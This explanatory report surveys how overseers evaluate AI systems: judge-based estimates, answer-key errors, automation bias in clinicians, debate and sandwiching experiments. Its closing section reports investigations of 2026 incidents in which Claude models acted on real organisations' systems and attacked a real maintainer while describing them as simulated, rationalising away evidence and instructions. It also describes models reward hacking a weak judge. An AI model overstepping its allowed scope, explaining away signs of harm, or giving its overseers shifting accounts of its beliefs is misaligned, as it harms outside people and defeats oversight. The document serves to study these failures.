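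A poor judge can make the interval wider than expert labels alone would. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this with a weight, λ, which multiplies the judge's verdicts in both terms. Setting λ to 1 gives the original formula, and setting it to 0 removes the judge's verdicts. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, so an overseer can choose the value that gives the narrowest interval.

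The possible saving has a limit, which Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*. If ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true ones, then no unbiased method can make *n* expert labels worth more than

$$\frac{n}{1-\rho^2}$$

They then consider a judge that is right about the system's answers at least half the time, but no more often than the system is right about the questions. For such a judge, ρ² is at most 0.5, so the overseer still needs at least half as many expert labels as it would without the judge, however many answers the judge assesses.

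Suppose a system gets five answers in 100 wrong, and a judge flags all five along with five right answers. The judge makes as many mistakes as the system. With λ at 1, its verdicts save no labels, because its bias is as hard to estimate as the system's error rate. The best weight is one half, which makes each label count as much as 1.9 labels would without the judge. If the judge wrongly flagged ten right answers instead of five, each label would count as only 1.4, even with the best weight for that judge. The saving was slightly more than half in the earlier example, but there the judge was right about 93% of the answers and the system got only 82% right.

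Dorner and colleagues calculated how many expert labels an AI judge could save on two common tests, one of multiple-choice questions and one of chatbot replies. Yes-or-no verdicts from the judge made each expert label worth less than two labels used alone, except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. A judge can agree with experts most of the time and still save no labels. If a system is right 95% of the time, a judge that approves every answer agrees with the experts 95% of the time, but its verdicts carry no information.

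The limit doesn't apply when judging is much easier than answering. A judge that makes a fifth as many mistakes as the system could reduce the number of labels needed to as little as a tenth. Overseers can therefore save the most labels on work that is easy to check, and the fewest on the newest models' hardest work, where expert labels are also the most expensive.

### Answers that have leaked

A model may have seen a test's answers during training. The survey *LLMs-as-Judges* (2024) warns that fixed test sets are prone to this. If a model has memorised the answers to 150 of 300 items and gets 10% of the others wrong, its measured error rate is 5%, half its rate on new questions. Overseers can reduce the problem by keeping items private and replacing them regularly. Litvak published the 100 planted errors knowing this would end their use as a test, and expects other researchers to plant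 new ones in other papers. A system may also behave differently when it recognises a test, so its test results may not apply to ordinary work.

### Answer keys that share the system's errors

Errors in the answer key can make a model look worse or better than it is. Suppose a model gets ten of 100 items wrong and the key is wrong on five. The measured error rate is 15% if the key's errors fall on items the model got right, and 5% if they match five of the model's wrong answers.

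Mahmud found that wrong labels had made the models reviewing the designs look worse than they were. Six of the original 120 designs labeled faulty worked correctly and had failed only because of quirks in the simulation. Those six accounted for half of the faults that the models had apparently missed.

Errors in an answer key are harder to notice when the system shares them, because the system's answers then agree with the key. Shared errors are a particular risk when a model helps write the key. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), human experts scored 15 of 54 test items, and a model calibrated against those experts scored the other 39. On most of the test, therefore, a judge's score measured its agreement with another model. If an overseer had used the majority vote of Kohli's nine judges as the key, the key would have been wrong on the 51 items that all nine got wrong, and would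 have marked every judge that voted with the majority as right.

Correcting a system's bias can also look harmful when the answer key shares that bias. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) describes adjusting a judge's rankings to remove a preference for long answers. On a set where GPT-4's rankings served as the answer key, the adjusted judge recovered 52% of the top two answers, down from 58% before the adjustment. GPT-4 rewards detail, so its rankings may have contained the same preference, and the score alone can't show whether the longer answers were better.

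In *A Closed-Form Estimator and Diagnostic Battery for Anchor–Judge Error Correlation*, Sunkavalli (2026) tries to measure how far a set of reference scores, called an *anchor*, shares the judges' errors. In the model, each judge's score is the sum of the item's true quality, an error common to all the judges, and an error of its own. Each anchor score also starts from the true quality but may contain part of that common error.

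Suppose true quality has a variance of 1 and the common error a variance of 0.8. The covariance between two judges, *K*, is then 1.8. A clean anchor has a covariance of 1 with the judges, and subtracting this from *K* gives 0.8, the correct variance of the common error. If the anchor contains half of the common error, its covariance with the judges is 1.4. An overseer who assumes the anchor is clean will calculate the variance of the common error as 0.4, half its true value.

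With two anchors, the overseer doesn't have to assume that either is clean. If *M*₁ and *M*₂ are their covariances with the judges and *P* is their covariance with each other, the variance of true quality is

$$\sigma_t^2 = \frac{KP - M_1M_2}{(K+P)-(M_1+M_2)}$$

If both anchors contain half of the common error, *P* is 1.2 and the formula gives (2.16 − 1.96)/(3.0 − 2.8) = 1, which is correct.

The method works in simulations, but nobody has yet validly applied it to a real panel. It assumes that every judge responds equally strongly to true quality and to the common error. Sunkavalli tested a panel of three human raters and a panel of six language models from different providers, and both failed a preliminary check of this assumption. Sunkavalli applied the method to the language-model panel anyway, using three artificial anchors whose errors had correlations of 0, 0.4 and 0.7 with the judges'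 common error. The method estimated these correlations at 0.89, 0.96 and 1.03. The first estimate is far too high, and the last is impossible because a correlation cannot exceed 1.

Even when its assumptions hold, this method can't detect a bias that affects all the judges and all the anchors equally, because the formula counts the bias as part of true quality. To find such a bias, an overseer needs some reference answers from a source that doesn't share it, such as a measurement or a later outcome.

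## Can an overseer who knows less than the system still judge it?

An overseer who knows less than an AI system can judge its overall reliability from its record on questions whose answers have since become known. Judging a single answer is much harder. In studies from 2025 and 2026, doctors and other professionals missed many errors in AI output, even after training in how to evaluate it. An overseer can also have two models argue for opposite answers. This helps in some experiments, but at least one model must be able to point out what is wrong.

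### Five kinds of evidence open to a novice

In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates wonders whether anyone can tell a real doctor from someone pretending to be one. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks a version of this question: how can a novice have good reason to trust one expert more than another when the two disagree? He considers five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals by third parties, the experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

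Suppose a patient asks a language model whether two medicines are safe to take together. The model has learned that they are, which is false, and it explains its answer fluently.

The patient can check only part of the explanation. Goldman calls a statement *exoteric* if a novice can find out whether it is true, and *esoteric* if only an expert can. The claim that a cited study exists is exoteric, but the claim that it supports the model's conclusion is usually esoteric. *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (Ashoo, 2026) notes that even a physician may have to redo the whole analysis to check that the conclusion follows from all the evidence.

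A novice who can't assess an argument directly can still watch how the experts argue. If one expert rebuts every point and the other never rebuts any, Goldman takes this as some evidence that the first knows more. He trusts quick, smooth replies much less, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses also give them. A language model writes smoothly whether it is right or wrong, so its fluency is almost no evidence that it is right. It may also have an answer to every objection even when it is wrong, since most of the false beliefs that Slocum and colleagues implanted in models survived a debate with another model.

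Explanations can even make an overseer's judgement worse. In a randomised trial with 111 medical students, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026, *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*) found that misleading AI explanations lowered the students' diagnostic accuracy, while correct explanations did not significantly raise it compared with no explanation.

The patient could ask a second model. Goldman uses Bayes' rule to work out how much its agreement would be worth. Let *H* be the claim, and let *X* and *Y* be the events that the first and second experts accept it. The novice should multiply the odds of *H* by

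$$\frac{P(X \mid H)}{P(X \mid \text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(Y \mid X, H)}{P(Y \mid X, \text{not } H)}$$

An expert who accepts 90% of true claims and 10% of false ones is nine times as likely to accept a true claim as a false one, so their acceptance raises a novice's confidence in a claim from 50% to 90%. A second expert's agreement adds nothing if they are just as likely to agree when the claim is false as when it is true, whether they agree 80% of the time or always repeat the first expert. If the second expert would accept 90% of the true claims that the first accepts and 60% of the false ones, their agreement raises the novice's confidence only to 93%. If the second expert were independent and as reliable as the first, it would raise it to almost 99%. Because different models' errors are correlated, a second model's agreement is weaker evidence than an independent opinion.

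Goldman treats credentials and ratings as another form of agreement, because the people who certify an expert check that the expert's methods and beliefs match their own. Passing a medical exam therefore shows that a model's answers match the examiners' on the questions they asked. The patient learns little from this if the exam left out these two medicines, or if the examiners share the model's false belief.

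Evidence of interests and biases helps catch people who have a reason to mislead. Goldman cites a study of reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of nonprofit-sponsored reports reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. In the example, however, the model has no motive to deceive the patient, so looking for one and finding none would only make a sincere error look more trustworthy. Goldman considers a bias that affects a whole field more serious and harder for a novice to notice. A falsehood common in training text would similarly affect models from many developers.

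Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence. He argues that a novice can sometimes tell which past answers were right, because a statement that only experts can judge at first (an "esoteric" one) can later become one that novices can check (an "exoteric" one). Few people today could work out whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone standing there on the day will be able to see whether there is one. Similarly, someone who can't repair an air conditioner can tell whether it works after the repair.

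A track record can expose sincere errors because the outcome doesn't depend on what the expert believed. But like known-answer items, it gives an error rate across many answers, which the patient can't use to determine whether this particular answer is wrong. *Experts* also concedes that novices often can't obtain the records they need. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* agrees with Goldman that novices have little hope of settling such disputes by assessing the issue themselves, but argues for abandoning the problem.

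### How well do people catch AI errors?

Doctors who review AI advice know far more than Goldman's novice, but they still miss errors in it. This is partly due to *automation bias*, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard information that contradicts it. Researchers first described this bias in aviation.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The 44 participating physicians had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half the physicians, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. About 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers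 Clinicians Wrong*.

Physicians given error-free AI recommendations got the top diagnosis right in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for those whose recommendations included errors. The gap was probably larger on the three cases with flawed recommendations than across all cases. But both groups had AI advice, so the trial can't show whether physicians with flawed advice did worse than they would have with none.

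Experience helps an overseer judge a system's answers, but not enough to make those judgments reliable. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they thought came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists gave the right rating.

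| Radiologist's experience | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| High | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Reviewers in other fields miss errors too. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, some of which the researchers had deliberately made wrong. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 29% of errors two points off and 55% of errors four points off. If 50 of 1,000 ratings were wrong, reviewers like these would catch 22 errors and object to 95 correct ratings, so fewer than one in five of their objections would be justified. The experts also rarely changed their own ratings, even when they recognised that the AI's output was poor.

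When a doctor and an AI system make the same error, the doctor may have deferred to the system or made the mistake independently. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) reports an experiment that tried to separate the two. Thirteen family doctors held 260 consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant produced diagnoses in every consultation, but the doctors could see them in only some. When the assistant was wrong, the doctors' first diagnosis matched its error 56% of the time if they could see its suggestions and 39% if they could not.

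The difference was not statistically significant, but the 39% matters to an overseer. Doctors often reached the same wrong diagnosis without seeing the AI's, so hiding its answer from reviewers would prevent only some of the missed errors. Overall, the assistant helped. With it, the doctors included the right diagnosis among their top three in 75% of consultations, compared with 62% without it. (The assistant's manufacturer is among the authors' affiliations.)

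People can gain from AI advice on average while catching few of its errors. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) compared people's accuracy with and without AI assistance on 122 difficult questions. Seeing the AI's top two answers greatly improved their accuracy on the 46 questions the AI got right, but brought no meaningful gain on the 76 it got wrong. When people answered smaller parts of a question without seeing the AI's answer, they relied on the AI less but gained little.

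A reviewer who rejects an AI's advice has not necessarily found an error. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians diagnosed photographs of ears, then saw an image-recognition system's recommendation. They initially disagreed with it in 499 cases. In the 395 cases where they then accepted the recommendation, their final diagnosis was right 96% of the time. In the 104 where they rejected it, they were right only 32% of the time. Accepting advice from a system this accurate is usually sensible, which makes its remaining errors harder to catch.

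A warning can help reviewers decide when to look more closely. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested one in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 physicians recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1 for six cases, with errors inserted into three. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic-light signal based on ratings from three models of different families. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

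The researchers had planted these errors, so there was no particular reason to expect the three rating models to share them. If ChatGPT had stated a falsehood that all the models had learned, the light might well have been green.

### Debate in front of a weaker judge

*AI Safety via Debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes having two equally capable models argue for different answers while a person or weaker model judges which answer is right. The hope is that a lie is harder to defend than to refute, and that a judge who couldn't have found a flaw alone can recognise it once a debater points it out.

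This could let a judge check far more work than they could do themselves. Suppose a model gives a total for 1,024 invoices, and the judge has time to read only one.

1. A second model says that the total is wrong.
2. The first model has to give separate totals for each half of the invoices. If the overall total is wrong and the two halves add up to it, at least one half must also be wrong.
3. The second model picks a half that it thinks is wrong, and the first model splits that half in two.
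4. After ten splits, only one invoice is left, and the judge reads it.

The judge can now reject a false total without adding anything up, provided that the second model chose a wrong half each time.

Experiments usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single model argues for one answer, right or wrong, before the judge decides. In early tests with questions about a long text, short debates did not improve judges' accuracy. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports that debate beat consultancy in later tests where the debaters could quote from a text that the judge couldn't see. The advantage shrank when the judge could see the text, so debate may have helped mainly by giving the judge missing information.

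In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated without private information. One argued for a true statement about a scientific or technological development and the other for a false one, with three turns each. Judges answered before and after the debate, and about half the human judges began with a false belief about the general topic. The table shows results for people and for AI judges assigned no prior belief.

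| Judge | Method | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People | Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | Debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Debate seems to have helped people, whose score rose from 41% to 57.6%, but the evidence is weak. There were only two options, so judges who guessed again at random would have reached about 50%, and with roughly 90 judges, 57.6% isn't clearly better than guessing. Among the AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved significantly and Gemma became significantly worse. Claude Sonnet 4 also got worse, but its decline could be due to chance.

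Human judges' confidence after a debate was more informative. In a larger sample that included judges from another part of the experiment, 61% of all answers were right, compared with 75% of those given with at least 85% confidence. An overseer could accept the high-confidence answers and check the rest, but judges were that confident in only 28% of their answers.

Combining several people's votes also helped. Majority votes were right 43% of the time before the debate and 63% after it, though discussing the debate afterwards didn't improve accuracy further. When the judges were three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, having to reach a consensus through discussion lowered their accuracy from 49% to 44%. When consensus was optional, a judge who was the only one with a true prior belief gave up the right answer 26% of the time, while a judge who was the only one with a false prior belief adopted it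 18% of the time. In panels of different models, the second rate was higher than the first.

Elasky and colleagues studied when debate helps an AI judge. One model solved a programming or logic problem, and a critic could agree or disagree with the solution. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was right. On a measure that penalises both missed errors and false alarms, debate scored 7 to 16 points higher than consultancy in three of five combinations of models and made no difference in the other two.

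Debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's claims. A judge who only summarises the critic's objections is relying on testimony, as Goldman's novice does. One critique provided nearly all the benefit, so further rebuttals added work without helping. These two conditions remain a hypothesis because they rest on only five combinations.

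Collaboration may suit the weakest judges better than debate. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two models worked through their differences step by step instead of competing. The weakest judge did 6.3% better on average than with debate, while two stronger judges did 3.7% and 2.8% worse.

### Training models with debate

Developers can also use debate to train models, with the judge's verdict as the reward. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as judge. When the judge saw only the solution, the model learned to exploit the judge's mistakes, and the judge's approval kept rising while the share of correct answers fell.

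Adding a critic, whose reward rose when the judge rejected the solution, largely prevented this. The model's best accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded it for matching the true answers. Peak accuracy improved only slightly, but accuracy also held up as training continued, which is valuable when nobody has an answer key for deciding when to stop.

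The critic could exploit the judge too. In early experiments without word limits, critiques became much longer and the critic won almost every debate, because the judge favoured length. Limiting critiques to 150 words solved the problem, but the limit could also cut short a correct objection that needs more explanation. Kenton and colleagues think that training with debate will probably teach models to exploit the judge unless developers restrict the debaters.

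### When neither debater can find the flaw

Carro and colleagues always assigned one debater to argue for the true statement. Without such an assignment, two models that share a false belief have no reason to disagree. If both wrongly believe the patient's two medicines are safe together, a critic that is free to agree will agree. Making one model argue that the medicines are unsafe together would give the judge another side to consider, but that model would have to defend a claim it believes is false, and it may not know the evidence that proves the claim.

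Debate can also fail when one model knows that the other's conclusion is wrong. The other model may give an *obfuscated argument*, a long argument with a mistake that neither model can locate. Suppose one of the argument's 100 steps is false and the honest debater can't tell which. Whichever step it challenges, the judge has only a 1% chance of finding a mistake there. The honest debater is like the author in Makinson's preface paradox, who knows that the book contains an error but can't say where. The invoice example avoids this problem because the second model can check the total of each half.

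Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) offer a partial solution in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. One model, the *prover*, divides its claim into smaller claims. The other, the *estimator*, estimates the probability that each is true. The prover then challenges one of these probabilities as too high or too low, and the debate continues on that smaller claim.

The estimator can give each of the 100 steps a 99% probability of being correct, so it no longer has to find the false one. If the steps are independent, the whole argument then has only a 37% chance of being sound. A prover that doesn't know where the mistake is can't show which estimate is wrong. Under the paper's assumptions, an honest debater can win with about as much computation as its opponent needs.

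The main assumption is that true claims have *stable* arguments, whose conclusions change little when the probabilities of the steps change slightly. The 100-step argument isn't stable, because lowering each step from 100% to 99% lowers the conclusion from 100% to 37%. A true claim could therefore lose if the only known argument for it is a long chain in which every step has to hold. Several separate lines of evidence would make a more stable argument, but not every true claim has them. The method also can't expose a falsehood that both models believe, since the estimator would give it a high probability and the prover would have no reason to object.

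### Measuring oversight with sandwiching

To find out whether debate or any other method helps overseers, researchers need people who can tell when the overseers are wrong. Cotra (2021) proposed such a test, called *sandwiching* because the model's ability lies between that of non-experts and that of experts. Bowman and colleagues (2022) developed the idea and tried it on question answering. In the version that tests how well people oversee a model, the steps are:

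1. Researchers choose questions on which experts can judge the model's answers reliably but non-experts can't.
2. Non-experts judge the answers using the method under test, with no help from the experts.
3. Experts grade the non-experts' judgements.

Suppose non-experts alone judge 60% of answers correctly, non-experts using debate 75%, and experts 90%. Debate has then closed half the gap between non-experts and experts. But if the model is right 80% of the time, an overseer who approved every answer would be correct more often than the non-experts using debate. Researchers therefore also need to compare each method with approving every answer, and to report how many of the model's errors the overseers caught.

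*Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* shows why it matters to compare clinicians who have AI help with the AI alone. Clinicians included the right diagnosis among their top three in 37.2% of cases without AI help and 57.5% with it, and the advice rarely turned a right answer into a wrong one. But GPT-5 alone scored 77.1%, so the clinicians would have made more right diagnoses by simply accepting its answers.

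A method that works in a sandwiching experiment may stop working with a more capable model. In a study of debate and three other oversight games by Engels and colleagues (2025), cited by Elasky and colleagues, overseers succeeded less often as the system they oversaw became stronger. On questions where the model knows more than every available expert, experts can't grade the overseers as they usually do. Expert grades, like any answer key, may also share the model's errors. Researchers can avoid both problems by using questions that a later outcome has settled, as long as neither the overseers nor the models have seen the result.

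## How did investigators test what Claude models believed in the 2026 cyber incidents?

Four Claude models gained access to real organisations' systems during security tests, and most described those systems as part of a simulation or exercise. To test what the models believed, investigators compared the models' written accounts of their situation with how copies of them judged the same evidence in isolation, how the models answered questions, and whether they acted differently when the evidence changed. For Claude Mythos 5, the most serious case, the results fit biased reasoning better than an honest mistake, but they don't rule out that the model believed what it wrote.

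### The first explanation and its withdrawal

The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to find a piece of secret information on a fictional organisation's network. Anthropic told the models in its prompts that they had no internet access, but set no limits on where they could look. Neither Anthropic nor the outside company that built the tests knew that a misconfiguration had left the internet connection open. The overseers therefore held the first false belief in the case, and they could have found it by testing the connection.

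Anthropic eventually identified four incidents, covering seven test runs.

| Model | What it took the real systems to be | What it did as signs of reality appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Part of the exercise | Continued, though it tried eight times to end the task |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A real company taking part in the exercise | Continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Part of a simulated internet | Continued |
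| Internal research model | Part of a sealed replica of the internet | Eventually recognised a real company and stopped |

On 30 July, Anthropic described every incident except the one involving Opus 4.6, which it had not yet found, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It wrote that the models had acted under a "false belief" that everything they could reach was part of the exercise, and had "arguably reasonably" taken real systems for simulations. It considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. Its evidence came largely from the models' *chain of thought*, the reasoning a model writes out as it works.

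Early in its run, Mythos 5 wrote in its reasoning that its plan would be "NOT okay" on the real internet. It then concluded that the internet was simulated, partly because the systems gave the date as 2026. But a model always runs after its training data ends, so it should expect an unfamiliar date on a real system too.

A month later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic suspected the models of "motivated reasoning", but left open whether they had knowingly ignored signs that the systems were real. On 9 September, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), it withdrew its first explanation and conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said it believed. A model engaged in motivated reasoning can write the same sentences as one that is honestly mistaken.

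### Three readings of the same words

When Mythos 5 wrote that it was in a simulation, it may have sincerely held a false belief. It may instead have reasoned with a bias, reading the evidence in whatever way allowed it to continue. Or it may have been indifferent to the truth, and would have done the same whether the systems were real or not. The readings lead to roughly these predictions:

| Test | Sincere false belief | Biased reasoning | Indifference |
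|---|---|---|---|
| Show a fresh copy each piece of evidence on its own | Probably misreads it too | Reads it correctly | Reads it correctly |
| Add signs that the systems are real | Changes its mind and stops | Explains the signs away and continues | May change its mind, but continues |
| State plainly that the systems are real | Stops | Probably stops | Continues |

The readings overlap because a model could reach a conclusion through biased reasoning and then sincerely hold it, just as people often come to believe what suits them. The tests are better at showing whether Mythos 5's conclusion followed from the evidence than whether the model believed it.

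### Showing the evidence without the context

Anthropic took each output that Mythos 5 had received from its tools during the incident and showed it, alone, to a separate copy of the model. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be signs of a real system. In the original run, Mythos 5 had clearly identified these signs as real only about 1% of the time, described them as part of the simulation 72% of the time, and did not address whether they were real the other 27%.

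The copies had the same knowledge as the original, so Mythos 5 could recognise a real system. That counts against the simplest explanation for a sincere mistake, that the evidence was too subtle for the model.

The prompt could still have caused a sincere mistake. If an output is four times as likely to come from a real system as from a simulated one, a copy of the model that starts at 50% should raise its probability that the system is real to 80%. A copy that starts at 1%, because the prompt said it had no internet access, should raise it to only about 4%. Both have reasoned correctly. But after five such independent outputs in total, the second copy should have reached about 91%. Mythos 5 saw far more than five outputs and grew more certain that the system was simulated.

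Mythos 5 could dismiss evidence that it was on the real internet because it assumed the simulation was good enough to produce anything. It called what it saw "a very elaborate simulated-internet environment", and when real security scanners responded to its actions, it took them for scripted actors. This assumption fits biased reasoning well, since it made the conclusion that the internet was simulated almost impossible to disprove.

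The gap between 79% and 1% probably overstates the bias, because Anthropic asked the copies directly whether each output was real, while the original model had to raise the question itself. The internal research model allows a somewhat fairer comparison because it spent a long stretch of its run deliberating about that question. Its copies judged 66% of the evidence from that stretch to be real, while the original judged 31% to be real, 38% simulated and 24% ambiguous. The bias was smaller but still large enough to matter, since the model concluded that it was in a simulation 75% of the time when Anthropic reran the deliberation.

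### Asking the model partway through

Anthropic also stopped the Mythos 5 transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model committed to its plan, it acknowledged that they might in about 88% of its answers. That share fell to about 15% by the 250th action, and almost to zero after the system replaced the run's long history with a summary. It stayed near zero while the model took its most harmful step. After a second summary much later, it jumped to about 40%.

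If Mythos 5 had been following the evidence, its acknowledgement that the systems might be real should have risen as signs of reality accumulated. It fell instead, which suggests that the model's commitment to the plan shaped its view of the facts. By the time it caused harm, it may have sincerely believed it was in a simulation, but it had chosen the plan when it could still see that the systems might be real. The jumps at the summaries suggest that its stated belief also depended on the wording of the history in its context.

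The model's answers varied with the audience. It acknowledged possible harm in 13% of its answers to an ordinary question and in 27% when the question invited a private note that its operators wouldn't read. It was also slightly less likely to acknowledge harm right after a dangerous action (13%) than after other actions (17%), but that difference is too small to be strong evidence.

When Mythos 5 admitted some chance of harm, Anthropic asked why it was continuing. In 56% of these cases, the model withdrew the admission and claimed to be certain that everything was simulated. It stopped or limited its actions in only 7%. In one exchange, it put the chance that its target was real at 5%, then called that figure "a lazy hedge" and lowered it to 1% or 2% without receiving any new evidence. Anthropic argues that at least one of the contradictory answers cannot be an honest report of the model's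 beliefs, but a model with no settled estimate could also give conflicting answers, as DeepSeek-V3 did with Adam Kalai's birthday. The direction of the change is stronger evidence than the contradiction, because the model revised its estimate towards the answer that let it continue.

The models also often answered a general question such as "What's going on?" differently from a specific one such as "Are you connected to the real internet?" Anthropic still trusts the chain of thought and follow-up answers more than its other methods, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. Both depend on the model knowing why it acted and reporting it honestly, and relying on the chain of thought had misled Anthropic in July.

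### Changing the evidence

To avoid relying on the model's own account of what it believed, Anthropic edited the transcript and reran the model from the point of the edit. If a belief guides an action, changing the belief should change the action.

When investigators added signs of a real system at the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan, the share of runs in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the exercise stayed at about 45%. In one run, it wrote that it was looking at either the real thing or a very complete simulation, and that it was "proceeding regardless".

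This is the best evidence for indifference, but it is weaker than it looks. The edits may have made the model mention that the target might be real without making it much more likely to believe so. When Anthropic asked the rerun models whether their actions might affect real people or systems, only 17% of those that had seen the added signs acknowledged that they might, compared with 10% of those that hadn't, and the margins of error overlapped.

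A plain statement had a much larger effect. When Anthropic added one line saying that the host was live on the public internet and not a replica, Mythos 5 never took the harmful step by its original route, although it searched for a simulated alternative in 22% of runs. A completely indifferent model would have carried on. The result fits a sincere belief that the line corrected, but it also fits biased reasoning, since the line left the model little room to explain the evidence away.

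Another experiment suggests that belief was only part of the explanation. Anthropic inserted a reminder to interact only with the systems named in the task. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of reruns when the reminder was the latest message, but in 40% when three of the model's own turns came between the reminder and the action. The instruction still applied three turns later, so a model that understood and acted on it should have stopped just as often. Anthropic found the same pattern in the research model and Opus 4.7, and suspects that a kind of momentum also affected how Mythos 5 interpreted new evidence.

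### A second incident with the same model

The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, had an incident with Mythos 5 in July after deliberately giving the model internet access. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions beyond the intended scope that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst run, it targeted the maintainer of a real software project, whom it described as a "persona" in the exercise. Axios reported in *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) that the institute's researchers could not at first say when the model had understood that it was acting in the real world.

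In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) edited Mythos 5's summary of its earlier work to include up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They either let the model continue in a simulation or asked it about its situation. After about four edits, the model answered more often than not that an attack would do harm and was out of scope. With all 16, it still attacked in every run. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in three of 25 runs.

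A sincere false belief doesn't explain this result well, at least if the model's answers reflect what it represents while working. They may not, because one copy of the model answered the question and another continued the task. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that the model's training may have generalised less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions. An overseer who stops a model to ask what it believes may therefore learn only how it answers such questions, not what it believes while working.

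The researchers also examined the model's reasons. Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants. A human who uses such assistants would have the same file, so the file isn't evidence either way. The researchers identified 15 types of clearly invalid justification, all of which supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. A confused but unbiased model would probably have made some bad arguments for the opposite conclusion too, so the one-sided errors are good evidence of bias.

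Mythos 5 gave invalid justifications more often than any other model tested, but five other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, also frequently attacked in situations where they said it would harm real people. That result depends partly on the question asked. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models, all from Anthropic, showed a clear mismatch between what they said and what they did. Depending on the model, 43% to 89% of the runs with an attack included no explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. In those runs, the model may have had no belief about whether it was causing such harm.

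### Opus 4.7 and a false belief about permission

Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. Its fictional target shared a name with a real company. When Anthropic asked whether it was dealing with a real company, it said yes 89% of the time. It said 75% of the time that it had permission to access the company's systems. It generally supposed that the organisers had arranged permission, since it could reach the company from the exercise network.

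Investigators edited the evidence in the transcript and confirmed which of these beliefs affected the model's actions. With the unedited transcript, Opus 4.7 acted on the real company's systems in about 69% of reruns. Adding a record showing that the company had existed for years left the figure almost unchanged, at 67%. Adding a notice that access was not permitted reduced it to 23%, and in most of the remaining cases the model read from the systems without changing anything. A direct note from the operator reduced it to zero. Because correcting the belief changed its actions, Opus 4.7 behaved much more like a system with a sincere false belief than Mythos 5 did.

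The model questioned who owned the systems or whether it had permission in only 1.5% of reruns. But when Anthropic asked who specifically had granted permission and whether that covered a real company's systems, the model conceded in every sample that it did not have permission. In one exchange it had just put the chance that it had permission at 95%, so an overseer who asked only for its confidence would have missed the mistake. Anthropic also asked what the model should do if it couldn't point to a specific grant, which may have led it to concede, but the concession was correct.

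### The model that stopped

In July, Anthropic had expressed "cautious optimism" because the internal research model stopped when it realised its target was real. When Anthropic reran the model from that moment, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. The original outcome may have been luck, so judging a model's beliefs from a single run can mislead.

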